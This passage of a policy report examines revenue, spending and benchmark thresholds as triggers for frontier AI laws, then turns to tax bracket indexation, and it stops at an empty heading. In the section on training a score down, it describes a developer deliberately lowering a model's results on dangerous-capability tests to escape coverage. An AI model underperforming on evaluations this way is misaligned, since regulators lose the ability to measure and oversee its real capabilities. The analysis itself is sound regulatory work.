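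Most of that difference comes from how often the test is applied rather than how many months of revenue it counts. The company is growing so quickly that its 36-month total is only about 9% higher than its 12-month total. The FRONTIER Act determines the total on the first day of every month. If California did the same with a 12-month total, the company would become a large developer on February 1, 2028.

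A calendar-year test gives a company more notice. By late April 2028, the imaginary company has already earned $500 million in revenue that year, so its managers have eight months to prepare for the duties that start in January. The public gets that notice only if the company publishes its revenue.

News reports can make a company seem further over the threshold than it is, because AI companies often quote *annualized* revenue, typically a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. When the imaginary company has earned $500 million in 12 months, its annualized revenue is about $1.2 billion. None of the tests in the first table uses an annualized figure.

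### Counting partner sales in full or in part

A company's reported revenue can also change with the accounting method. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI had annualized revenue of $70 billion. Axios then reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that the figure was about $50 billion. Sources said the higher figure included an adjustment to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

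Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for access to a model, and the provider keeps $30 and passes $70 to the developer. The developer's revenue is $100 if it counts the full sale and $70 if it counts only its own share. US accounting standards generally let a company report the full price if it controls the product before the customer receives it. A company that only arranges the sale for someone else reports its fee. The details of a contract can determine which treatment applies.

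OpenAI is above every revenue threshold by either count, but the choice matters more to a smaller company. If counting partner sales in full raised its revenue by the same 40%, a developer with $400 million would have $560 million and become a large developer in California, with no change in its models, customers or cash. The same would happen to any company with between about $357 million and $500 million on the lower count.

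Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act includes "gross revenues" in its definitions, though SB 53 defines "affiliate", "deploy" and "property". In ordinary business use, gross revenue means revenue before expenses, which favors counting the partner's share if that share is an expense. But a developer could argue that money its partner kept was never its revenue. A rule tied to audited financial statements would settle most disputes, although a new contract or accounting policy could still move a company across the threshold.

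Anthropic's test counts only revenue from AI, which can be hard to separate from other revenue. A software company that adds an AI assistant to its office programs without changing the price would have to decide how much of each subscription comes from AI. The state tests avoid this problem by counting all revenue, so a retailer or car maker with more than $500 million in sales becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model above 10^26 operations.

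The FRONTIER Act defines spending much more carefully. The bill counts money that a company pays or owes for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company treats the cost in its accounts or for tax. A developer that buys $2 billion of chips for training therefore can't reduce the total by spreading the cost over several years.

A company could still argue about what its chips are for, because answering users is not on the bill's list. If it bought $1.5 billion of chips and used 44% of their capacity to serve users, the share that Transformer reported for OpenAI, only $840 million would count as development, which is below the $1 billion threshold. If the law let the company revise that split, later moving some of the chips to training could raise the total without any new purchase.

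### What changes at the threshold

A notch is a threshold where a small increase brings a large new burden. Income tax brackets usually avoid notches because the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold. The $500 million revenue test creates a notch because a developer that exceeds it by one dollar takes on all the duties of a large developer.

In California, a smaller frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model that covers details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it every year. Its model reports must summarize its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

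The jump in obligations at the revenue threshold is larger in Illinois. Developers above it must hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act has two tiers. Developers in the lower tier must publish a risk framework, undergo an annual audit and pay a fee to register with the Commerce Department. Those in the upper tier must also hire a licensed verification organization to assess their safeguards continuously and report at least every six months. Each violation of either set of duties can cost up to $1 million per day. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill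 to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

A notch can make a company worse off for growing. Suppose crossing a $500 million sales threshold triggers duties that cost $5 million a year, and each additional dollar of sales brings 50 cents of profit before that cost. A company that grows from $500 million to $504 million in sales earns $2 million more but spends $5 million on compliance. It needs $510 million in sales to break even, so a company between $500 million and $510 million would have made more profit by not crossing the threshold.

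### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known study of this behavior is *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen. In France, many labor laws apply once a firm has 50 employees. It must then set up a works council and a health and safety committee, for example, and meet extra requirements to lay off a group of workers.

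The economists used data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. They assumed that better managers run larger firms. Without the laws, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases, following a power law. But the data show a bulge just below 50 employees and a gap just above. There are also fewer firms at larger sizes than a power law would give, because the laws keep adding to the cost of each worker.

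The economists estimated from the size of these departures that the laws cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labor would. They estimated the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, given how little French wages can fall. If wages were fully flexible, the loss would be 1.3%, because lower pay would absorb some of the cost that otherwise causes unemployment. These totals depend on the model, but the bulge below 50 is visible in the raw counts.

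Three features of AI companies make a similar bulge below $500 million unlikely. The first is how fast their revenue can grow. A French firm can stay at 49 employees for years, whereas a company growing 23% a month would pass from $500 million to $510 million in about three days. The company could avoid a calendar-year test by moving a contract from December to January, but only if it were very close to the threshold, and the delay would last only a year.

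Compliance costs also change differently with company size. French labor laws act like a charge on every worker, so they discourage hiring even at companies with well over 50 employees. Writing a risk framework or paying for an audit costs about the same whether a company has $600 million or $6 billion in revenue. That cost becomes trivial relative to revenue as the company grows, so a large company has little reason to limit its growth.

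There are also very few companies to compare. The French economists could see a bulge because thousands of firms had similar sizes. In mid-2025, Epoch AI knew of only two models likely to be above 10^26 operations, so nobody could tell from a chart of company sizes whether one developer was holding back its revenue.

The French evidence is more relevant to spending tests, because managers set a research budget much as they set headcount. A laboratory planning to spend $1.02 billion over three years could easily trim that to $990 million. A spending test also shares some of the weakness Dean Ball sees in a compute threshold, because it measures a cost that companies already want to cut. The FRONTIER Act's two conditions make avoidance even easier, because a company can escape the tier by staying below either one.

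### Dividing a company in two

A developer could try to keep its revenue low by training models in one company and selling access through another. All the state tests block this by including affiliates' revenue. In California, an affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control or shares a controlling owner with it, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries".

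This rule can also make measured revenue jump. If a company with $10 billion in sales buys a laboratory with $20 million in sales, the two become affiliates. On a natural reading of the statute, the laboratory becomes a large frontier developer on the day the acquisition closes, even though its own business has not grown.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate omits the word "directly". It covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", is controlled by it in that way, or shares a controlling owner with it in that way. Read literally, this includes a firm that a company owns through another firm, but not a subsidiary that it owns directly. A developer could then place its sales in a direct subsidiary and argue that they do not count. A court might well reject such an odd result, but Congress could remove the doubt by copying California's wording.

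Affiliate rules depend on control, so they do not cover a partner with only a minority stake. If an independent cloud company sells a developer's models and pays it a small royalty, the cloud company's revenue does not count toward the developer's total. New York's law may go further in some cases, because its definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The state could apply that definition to legally separate companies that trained a model together under a common plan.

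### Ways to soften a crossing

Lawmakers can make a revenue threshold less abrupt by averaging revenue over several years. Consider a company that sells $300 million in a normal year but $600 million in one exceptional year. California would treat it as a large developer for only one year, but by the end of that year the company would have written a framework and trained staff to maintain it. A test based on a three-year average would not cover the company, because its average never exceeds $400 million.

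Averaging works less well for a company that keeps growing. The imaginary company with 23% monthly growth would reach a three-year average of $500 million about five months after its 12-month revenue reached that level. By then, its 12-month revenue would be nearly $1.4 billion. A similar delay allowed Silicon Valley Bank to grow quickly before stricter rules applied. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem in its lower tier because its threshold for total three-year revenue is so low, though a new laboratory still needs time to accumulate $1 billion in spending.

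Grace periods leave the threshold in place but give a company time to comply. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company must publish its framework and retain an auditor within 90 days of *first* qualifying or within a year of enactment, whichever is later. Illinois also allows 90 days for its audit rules, which begin in January 2028 at the earliest, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*. A company growing 23% a month would be about 85% larger after 90 days. That delay is tolerable because it gives the company time to think its framework through, particularly as the basic duties of a frontier developer already apply.

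California's section on risk frameworks has no such period. A company whose own growth takes it past $500 million in revenue can see the threshold approaching during the year and prepare for January, but a laboratory that crosses it through a takeover may have no time to prepare.

Another option is to set the exit threshold below the entry threshold, so that a company near the line does not keep moving in and out. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted such a rule in 2020. A public company entered the group with the strictest reporting deadlines when outside investors held at least $700 million of its shares, and left only when that value fell below $560 million. A similar AI rule might start to apply to a company above $500 million and stop applying only below $400 million.

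None of the AI tests has a separate exit threshold, although the FRONTIER Act's 36-month period has a similar effect. If a developer with no other sales earns $60 million from a single contract, it meets the Act's lower revenue condition for about three years. In California, a developer is free of the heavier duties after one calendar year below $500 million, even if people still use its most powerful model.

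France's 2019 PACTE law delays the duties attached to many headcount thresholds until a firm has been at or above the threshold for five calendar years in a row. One year below restarts the count. This suits a bakery chain that hires a few people for a busy season. The same delay for AI developers would have left Anthropic outside the rules while its quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17 billion.

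## Benchmark scores and capability tests as legal triggers

A compute threshold can miss a small, efficient model that is as dangerous as a large one. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by testing models directly and imposing a duty when a score passes a threshold. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a definition based on capability is more likely to stay accurate as training methods improve. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, add that capability depends heavily on the quality of the training data, which a count of operations does not measure.

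The usual tool for measuring capability is a benchmark, a standardized set of questions or tasks that yields a score. None of the frontier AI statutes in the EU, California, New York or Illinois sets a benchmark score above which duties apply. The EU's AI Act mentions benchmarks without giving a figure, and the three states use computing operations and revenue.

California's vetoed SB 1047 came closer to using benchmark scores as a trigger. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations "in 2024", judged by commonly used benchmarks, but it named no test or score. The final version dropped this clause, which had extended coverage to efficient models, and narrowed coverage by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million.

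### High-impact capabilities in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, a model can qualify through an evaluation with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", even if its training compute is below 10^25 operations.

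The European Commission can also designate a model as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. One criterion is benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use. The others are the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered users.

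The only number in the annex concerns reach. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex gives no passing score for any test and no weights for combining the criteria, although the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* states that thresholds and benchmarks "should be strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk.

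### A formula for a legal score

The study by Hobbhahn and colleagues shows what a numerical trigger under the Act might look like. The Commission's science service published it in October 2025 as outside advice, not as official policy. The method combines several benchmark scores using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted sum that best captures the differences among models. Using data from more than 30 models, the authors gave each of four tests a weight:

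| Test | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad multiple-choice exam | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Very hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

To find a model's overall score, a tester writes each result as a fraction (70% is 0.70), multiplies it by the weight for that test, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 0.99, which becomes the threshold if the regulator chooses GPT-4o as its reference model. A perfect result on all four tests gives 4.90.

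A model that gets 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval would have an overall score of 0.97, just below the threshold. Two more correct answers among the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would raise the score to 1.01 and bring the model under the law. Chance could produce that difference in a single run, so the proposal averages three runs for three of the four tests.

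To avoid running the full set of tests on weak models, the paper suggests starting with MMLU-Pro and stopping if the score is below 65%. A model that passes would then take GPQA-diamond, with an illustrative minimum of 40%, and MATH-level-5, with an illustrative minimum of 45%.

### Triggers in developers' own policies

AI companies already use capability triggers in their safety policies, but mostly describe them in words. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

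Because this definition contains no score, OpenAI has to judge whether the test results satisfy it. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the company announced that preliminary results were too strong to rule out the Critical level, and it expanded its safeguard testing. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach that level.

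Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold.

These policies can gain legal force indirectly. California requires large frontier developers to follow the risk frameworks they publish, so a capability trigger in a framework can bind the company that wrote it. The company still chooses the trigger and can revise it.

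### Why small improvements produce large jumps

Suppose an attack on a network takes 30 correct steps in a row, and a model has the same chance of getting each step right. If that chance is 90%, the model completes the attack about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). If it is 98%, the model succeeds about 55% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 30-step task |
|---|---|---|
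| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 98% cuts errors by four-fifths but makes success on the longer task 13 times as likely. The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard and that one mistake ends the attempt. Real models can often notice an error and try again, so they may succeed more often than the table shows.

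A similar pattern appears in The Last Ones, a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, a 38% increase, and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. This change would have counted as a moderate improvement under a law that measured steps, but as a new capability under one that measured completed attacks.

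### The debate over sudden abilities

Researchers have argued about such jumps for years. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In arithmetic, one of their examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2×10^22 operations, and then scores rose sharply. Such abilities seemed impossible to predict from the performance of smaller models.

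Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring method. An arithmetic test usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models improved smoothly. This is the step calculation with digits in place of steps.

Later work supports parts of both positions. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), the basis for the European formula, found that several supposedly sudden abilities follow smooth S-shaped curves that smaller models can help predict. But Du and colleagues' *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave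 partial credit.

A sudden rise in completed attacks matters for a law about cyberattacks, even if the underlying skill improves gradually. The danger really does increase, because an attack that stalls at step 22 usually does much less damage than one that succeeds. The smoother measure can help a regulator anticipate the jump.

### Two tests that fell in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and leading AI models scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% with the same two setups. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026)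 also gives the November figures.

Models beat AISI's network tests almost as quickly. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to succeed on The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks, and the hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

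The conditions favored the attackers because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore does not show how often an attack using the public version of either model would succeed.

A graded set of tests shows a less abrupt change between the same generations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security tester Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on finding flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. A regulator using these results would have seen a large improvement with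 room for more, whereas Zero Energy would have shown only complete failure and complete success.

### How the test setup decides coverage

A benchmark score depends on the software that connects the model to the test, known as a harness. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes between moves. An adapted version preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

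| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | About 80% | |

A law with a 75% threshold would cover only Fable 5.2 if it specified the standard setup, but would cover the two Astra models and Gemini 4 Argon if it specified the adapted one. The choice of setup would therefore determine which companies had to comply.

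Even within one setup, the score depends on the reasoning setting the developer chooses. On the standard version, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting, 17.5% at a low one and 35.2% with reasoning turned off. A law with a threshold of 50% would also have to specify the reasoning setting.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model kept its reasoning and condensed old material, settings OpenAI already used in its products. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize defended its standard method as a way to compare companies fairly. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

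Each method suits a different legal purpose. The European proposal ranks models against one another, so Hobbhahn and colleagues want identical conditions and do not need every model's best performance. A trigger for dangerous hacking ability should use the strongest setup that an attacker could plausibly obtain, because a real attacker would have no reason to use a weaker one. But with such a trigger, someone can improve the harness after a model's release and push its score over the threshold without changing the model.

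### Tests that run out of room

A test saturates when leading models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims saturation of three tests in a single release, with 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. Once this happens, a legal trigger set at a score of 90% still identifies models that have the ability but cannot distinguish the most dangerous from those that have merely caught up. The trigger also covers more models as cheaper ones reach the same score.

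Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. They would replace saturated benchmarks, and update the threshold, every six months. Their published formula included HumanEval, which they thought might have been saturated by May 2025, five months before publication and nearly a full review interval. Even on the standard setup, ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months, so a review every six months could have missed the whole rise.

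Replacing a test also means that new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and a score of 40% on it will not mean the same as 40% on its predecessor. Whoever sets the next threshold will have to decide again how strict it should be.

### Training a score down

Developers can lower a model's score as well as raise it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. This reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

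A law with a threshold of 85% would have covered the first version and exempted the second. If the model really lost some of its ability to attack computers, this is a good result, because the threshold would give a developer a reason to make its product safer. But Moonshot published the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) in November, so other people could train it on attack material and restore some of the lost ability after any legal test at release.

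A dishonest developer could train the model to fail the specific test questions while keeping the ability they test, or run the test with poor tools and too little time. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, look for signs of it in the data and rely on whistleblowers. If a regulator got a much better score using the developer's stated method, the regulator's score would count.

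They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, since customers may avoid a model that does badly at mathematics or programming. This works for general benchmarks, but a developer could advertise a low score on a hacking or bioweapons test as a sign of safety. A law that relies on tests of dangerous abilities would therefore need stronger checks against cheating.

### A score comes too late for some duties

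Unlike training compute, a model's final score is unknown until training is finished. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that this makes capability definitions hard to use for regulating development, although they can still be used to regulate release. By the time the score is known, the developer has spent the money, employees may be using the model, and the weights may have been exposed to theft for weeks. A duty to secure the weights during training therefore needs another trigger, such as planned compute, while capability tests can be used at later stages.

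Testing during training can shorten the delay. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that better automated tests and training measurements could identify worrying models before a company runs a full assessment. These early results would still need confirmation, because models often gain abilities late in training and from tools that developers add afterwards.

### Batteries, indices and independent testers

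Combining many tests makes the result harder to manipulate and reduces the effect of a flaw in any one test. It does less to prevent a jump in the combined score when models improve on many tests together. GPT-6 Astra reached near-perfect scores in mathematics, puzzles and hacking at once, so an average of those three tests would have jumped too.

A composite index can also hide a specific danger. The *ADELE technical blog* objects to methods that reduce many tests to a few underlying factors, because AI models have uneven abilities and the factors may not predict how the models perform on new tasks. Moonshot's change would barely affect an index made of mathematics and general knowledge, even though it matters a great deal to a rule about cyberattacks. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes using safety benchmarks alongside capability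 tests, which would keep some of the information about specific dangers.

Independent testers can choose the harness, keep questions secret and try harder to elicit a model's capabilities than a developer that hopes to stay exempt, but they also need workable tests. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate frontier models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that there are no agreed methods yet for testing several of the risks, including loss of control, and that the center would develop them with the companies whose models it evaluates. If the center missed its deadline, a developer could release the model anyway. Khan suggests that government staff could test the models of roughly five frontier companies faster and more independently than a new industry of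 private assessors could.

### Warning margins below the threshold

A regulator can also set a warning line below the legal threshold and begin closer supervision there. In the 30-step example, suppose heavy duties apply at a 50% success rate and the warning line is 5%. The model reaches 5% at about 90.5% accuracy per step and 50% at about 97.7%, so its error rate per step must halve about twice between the two. If errors halve every six months, the regulator gets about a year's notice.

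This works only if someone tests models while they are between the two lines, and no model tested on Zero Energy was between them. The number of steps a model completes, or the length of task it can manage, is a better basis for a warning because it changes even when the success rate is zero.

AISI measures capability by task length, meaning the time human experts would need for the same work. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A margin of one doubling would therefore allow eight months for preparation under the November estimate, but less than five under the February one.

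OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra suggests a margin that does not depend on a forecast. The company began preparing for the Critical level when it could no longer rule it out, before it had proof. A law could similarly impose duties once a developer cannot show that a model is below the threshold. It would cover some harmless models while testing was inconclusive, but it would give their developers a strong reason to pay for better tests.

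## Tax bracket creep and automatic indexation

Income tax has the longest record of indexation, because tax brackets are set in money, which usually loses value. When pay and prices rise together but the brackets stay fixed, workers move into higher brackets without becoming richer. The resulting rise in tax is called bracket creep, which British officials call fiscal drag.

### How bracket creep works

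Suppose a country taxes the first $50,000 of income at 20% and anything above that at 40%. A worker earns $60,000, and then pay and prices both rise by 10%.

| | Before | After, bracket fixed | After, bracket indexed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $60,000 | $66,000 | $66,000 |
| Income at which the 40% rate starts | $50,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Tax | $14,000 | $16,400 | $15,400 |
| Tax as a share of pay | 23.3% | 24.8% | 23.3% |
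| Pay after tax, in the original prices | $46,000 | $45,091 | $46,000 |

With a fixed bracket, the worker loses $909 of real income although the legislature has not changed the tax. A colleague whose pay goes from $48,000 to $52,800 starts paying the 40% rate, also without a real raise. If the bracket rises 10% with prices, both workers pay the same share of their income as before.

### Inflation and the 1981 law

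US consumer prices rose 11.3% in 1979, 13.5% in 1980 and 10.3% in 1981. The share of taxpayers facing a rate of 30% or more on their last dollar of income rose from about 3% in 1960 to 34% by 1981, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Tax Indexing*, a paper that argued for indexation. *Tax Indexing* attributed the whole increase to bracket creep, though real income growth over those two decades must have caused some of it.

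Congress cut taxes several times in the 1970s, and income tax receipts were a little under 9% of the economy in both 1970 and 1980, so bracket creep did not greatly increase the share collected. But it raised taxes without a vote, and Congress could then vote to return some of the money.

The Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 cut tax rates in stages and lowered the top rate from 70% to 50% (Joint Committee on Taxation, *General Explanation of the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981*, 1981). From January 1985, it also indexed the brackets, the personal exemption and the standard deduction (the amounts people can earn before paying tax), raising each by the percentage increase in the consumer price index since fiscal year 1983. For example, if the index had risen 4%, a bracket starting at $50,000 would have moved to $52,000.

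Some members of Congress wanted to repeal indexation before it took effect. The Congressional Budget Office's *Distributional Implications of Repeal or Delay of Income Tax Indexation* (1983) estimated what repeal would cost typical families whose pay only kept up with prices. A family of four that earned $10,000 in 1983 would owe $585 in 1988 instead of $397, an increase of 47%. A family that earned $500,000 would owe only 1.7% more, because most of its income was already in the top bracket. As a share of after-tax income, the loss would be greatest for a family earning $100,000, at 2.3%.

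Congress kept the indexation law. Inflation had fallen to around 4% by the time it took effect, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tax Indexing Is Back, but in Danger of a New Demise* notes, so the first adjustments were small. According to Time's *Taxmen Give and Take*, a single person with an income of $20,000 would save $47 in 1985.

### The alternative minimum tax

The 1981 law left some amounts in the tax code unindexed, including the exemption in the alternative minimum tax. Congress created this tax to stop rich people from using deductions to avoid tax altogether. Taxpayers calculate what they owe under the ordinary rules and again under rules that allow fewer deductions but exempt a large fixed amount of income, and they pay whichever total is higher.

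In 1993 Congress set the alternative minimum tax exemption for married couples at $45,000. Congress had indexed the ordinary tax to inflation but not this exemption, so inflation pushed more people into the alternative tax each year. The tax cuts of 2001 pushed in still more by reducing what people owed under the ordinary rules. Congress responded with a series of temporary increases in the exemption, none of which lasted more than a few years.

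One of these fixes expired at the end of 2011. About 4 million taxpayers owed the alternative tax for that year, but more than 30 million would have owed it for 2012 under the old exemption. President Obama signed a new law on January 2, 2013, after the tax year had ended. It set the 2012 exemption for couples at $78,750 and indexed it from then on.

Congress had put off a permanent fix partly because it looked expensive. Official forecasts were based on each temporary fix expiring on schedule, so they included revenue that Congress had repeatedly declined to collect. The permanent fix in 2013 cost about $1.8 trillion over ten years when measured against those forecasts. Correcting an unindexed threshold therefore appears to give up more revenue the longer lawmakers wait.

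### Taxing Social Security benefits

Since 1984, retired Americans have paid income tax on part of their Social Security benefits if their income is high enough. The tax begins at $25,000 for a single person and $32,000 for a couple, counting half of the benefits as income. In 1993 Congress added a second pair of thresholds, at $34,000 and $44,000, above which people pay tax on a larger part of their benefits. Congress has never indexed any of the four thresholds.

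Social Security benefits rise with prices, so each increase brings more people closer to these fixed thresholds. Fewer than 10% of families receiving benefits owed the tax in 1984. In 2015 the Social Security Administration projected that an average of about 56% would owe it each year until 2050. If the $25,000 threshold had kept up with prices, it would have been above $75,000 by 2025.

Congress acted every time the alternative minimum tax was about to reach more than 25 million additional people at once. But it has left the thresholds for taxing Social Security benefits alone for more than four decades, as that tax has reached a few more people each year. Raising those thresholds would also weaken the finances of Social Security and Medicare, whose trust funds receive the extra revenue.

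### The British freeze

The United Kingdom indexes tax thresholds to inflation by default, but Parliament can suspend the increases. Two Labour members of Parliament, Jeff Rooker and Audrey Wise, forced this default on their own party's government in 1977. Unless Parliament intervenes, the main thresholds now rise each April by the previous September's inflation rate, as the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official budget forecaster, explains in *Personal allowance and higher rate threshold freeze* (2021).

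In March 2021 Rishi Sunak, then the chancellor (finance minister), announced a freeze until April 2026 on the personal allowance of £12,570, which people can earn free of income tax, and on the £50,270 threshold for the 40% rate. Later chancellors extended the freeze by two years and then by three, to April 2031. John Healey kept it in the October 2026 Budget, according to IBTimes UK's *Income Tax Warning* (2026).

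The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Unfreezing the personal allowance* (2026) estimates that the UK's tax-free personal allowance would now be £16,070, or £3,500 higher, if it had kept up with inflation. At the basic rate of 20%, the difference costs a typical taxpayer £700 a year.

| Estimated effect of the freeze | |
|---|---|
| Extra income taxpayers, 2026–27 | 4.9 million |
| Extra income taxpayers, 2030–31 | 6.1 million |
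| Extra revenue by the end of the decade | £67 billion a year |

The revenue figure is a March 2026 OBR estimate, reported in GB News' *Rachel Reeves's stealth tax raid on working people*. The OBR also expects the share of taxpayers paying the higher rates to rise from 15% in 2021–22 to 24% in 2030–31. *OBR warns Healey* (Alencar, 2026) reports that David Miles of the OBR told MPs in November 2026 that the freeze was one of three main reasons for weak growth in household incomes.

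The number of taxpayers would have risen even with indexation to inflation because, as the IFS points out, incomes usually grow faster than prices. The freeze also follows large increases in the allowance in the early 2010s, and in 2030–31 the allowance should still be worth more in real terms than in 2011–12.

### The case for indexation

The main argument for indexation is that bracket creep raises taxes without a vote, whereas a legislature that wants more revenue can vote for a higher rate and defend the decision. Parliament did vote for the British freeze, but it had little idea how large a tax rise it was approving. In March 2021 the official forecast for inflation in 2022–23 was 1.9%, and the actual figure was 10.0%. Forecasters expected the freeze to add 1.3 million taxpayers by 2025–26, and by 2026–27 it had added almost four times that number.

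Higher inflation still makes the freeze more severe. According to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), an extra percentage point on both pay and prices would bring in £7 billion a year from income tax and National Insurance, a payroll tax. It would bring in about £2.5 billion less if thresholds were indexed.

Supporters of indexation also value predictability, though a fixed threshold is predictable in cash terms. British workers know that the allowance will be £12,570 in 2030 if the freeze lasts, but not what that amount will buy. Indexation keeps the real value roughly constant but leaves the cash amount uncertain until the government publishes the latest price index. People planning years ahead usually care more about the real value, while an accountant preparing this year's return needs the exact cash amount. A formula that uses last year's inflation can provide both.

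### The case against it

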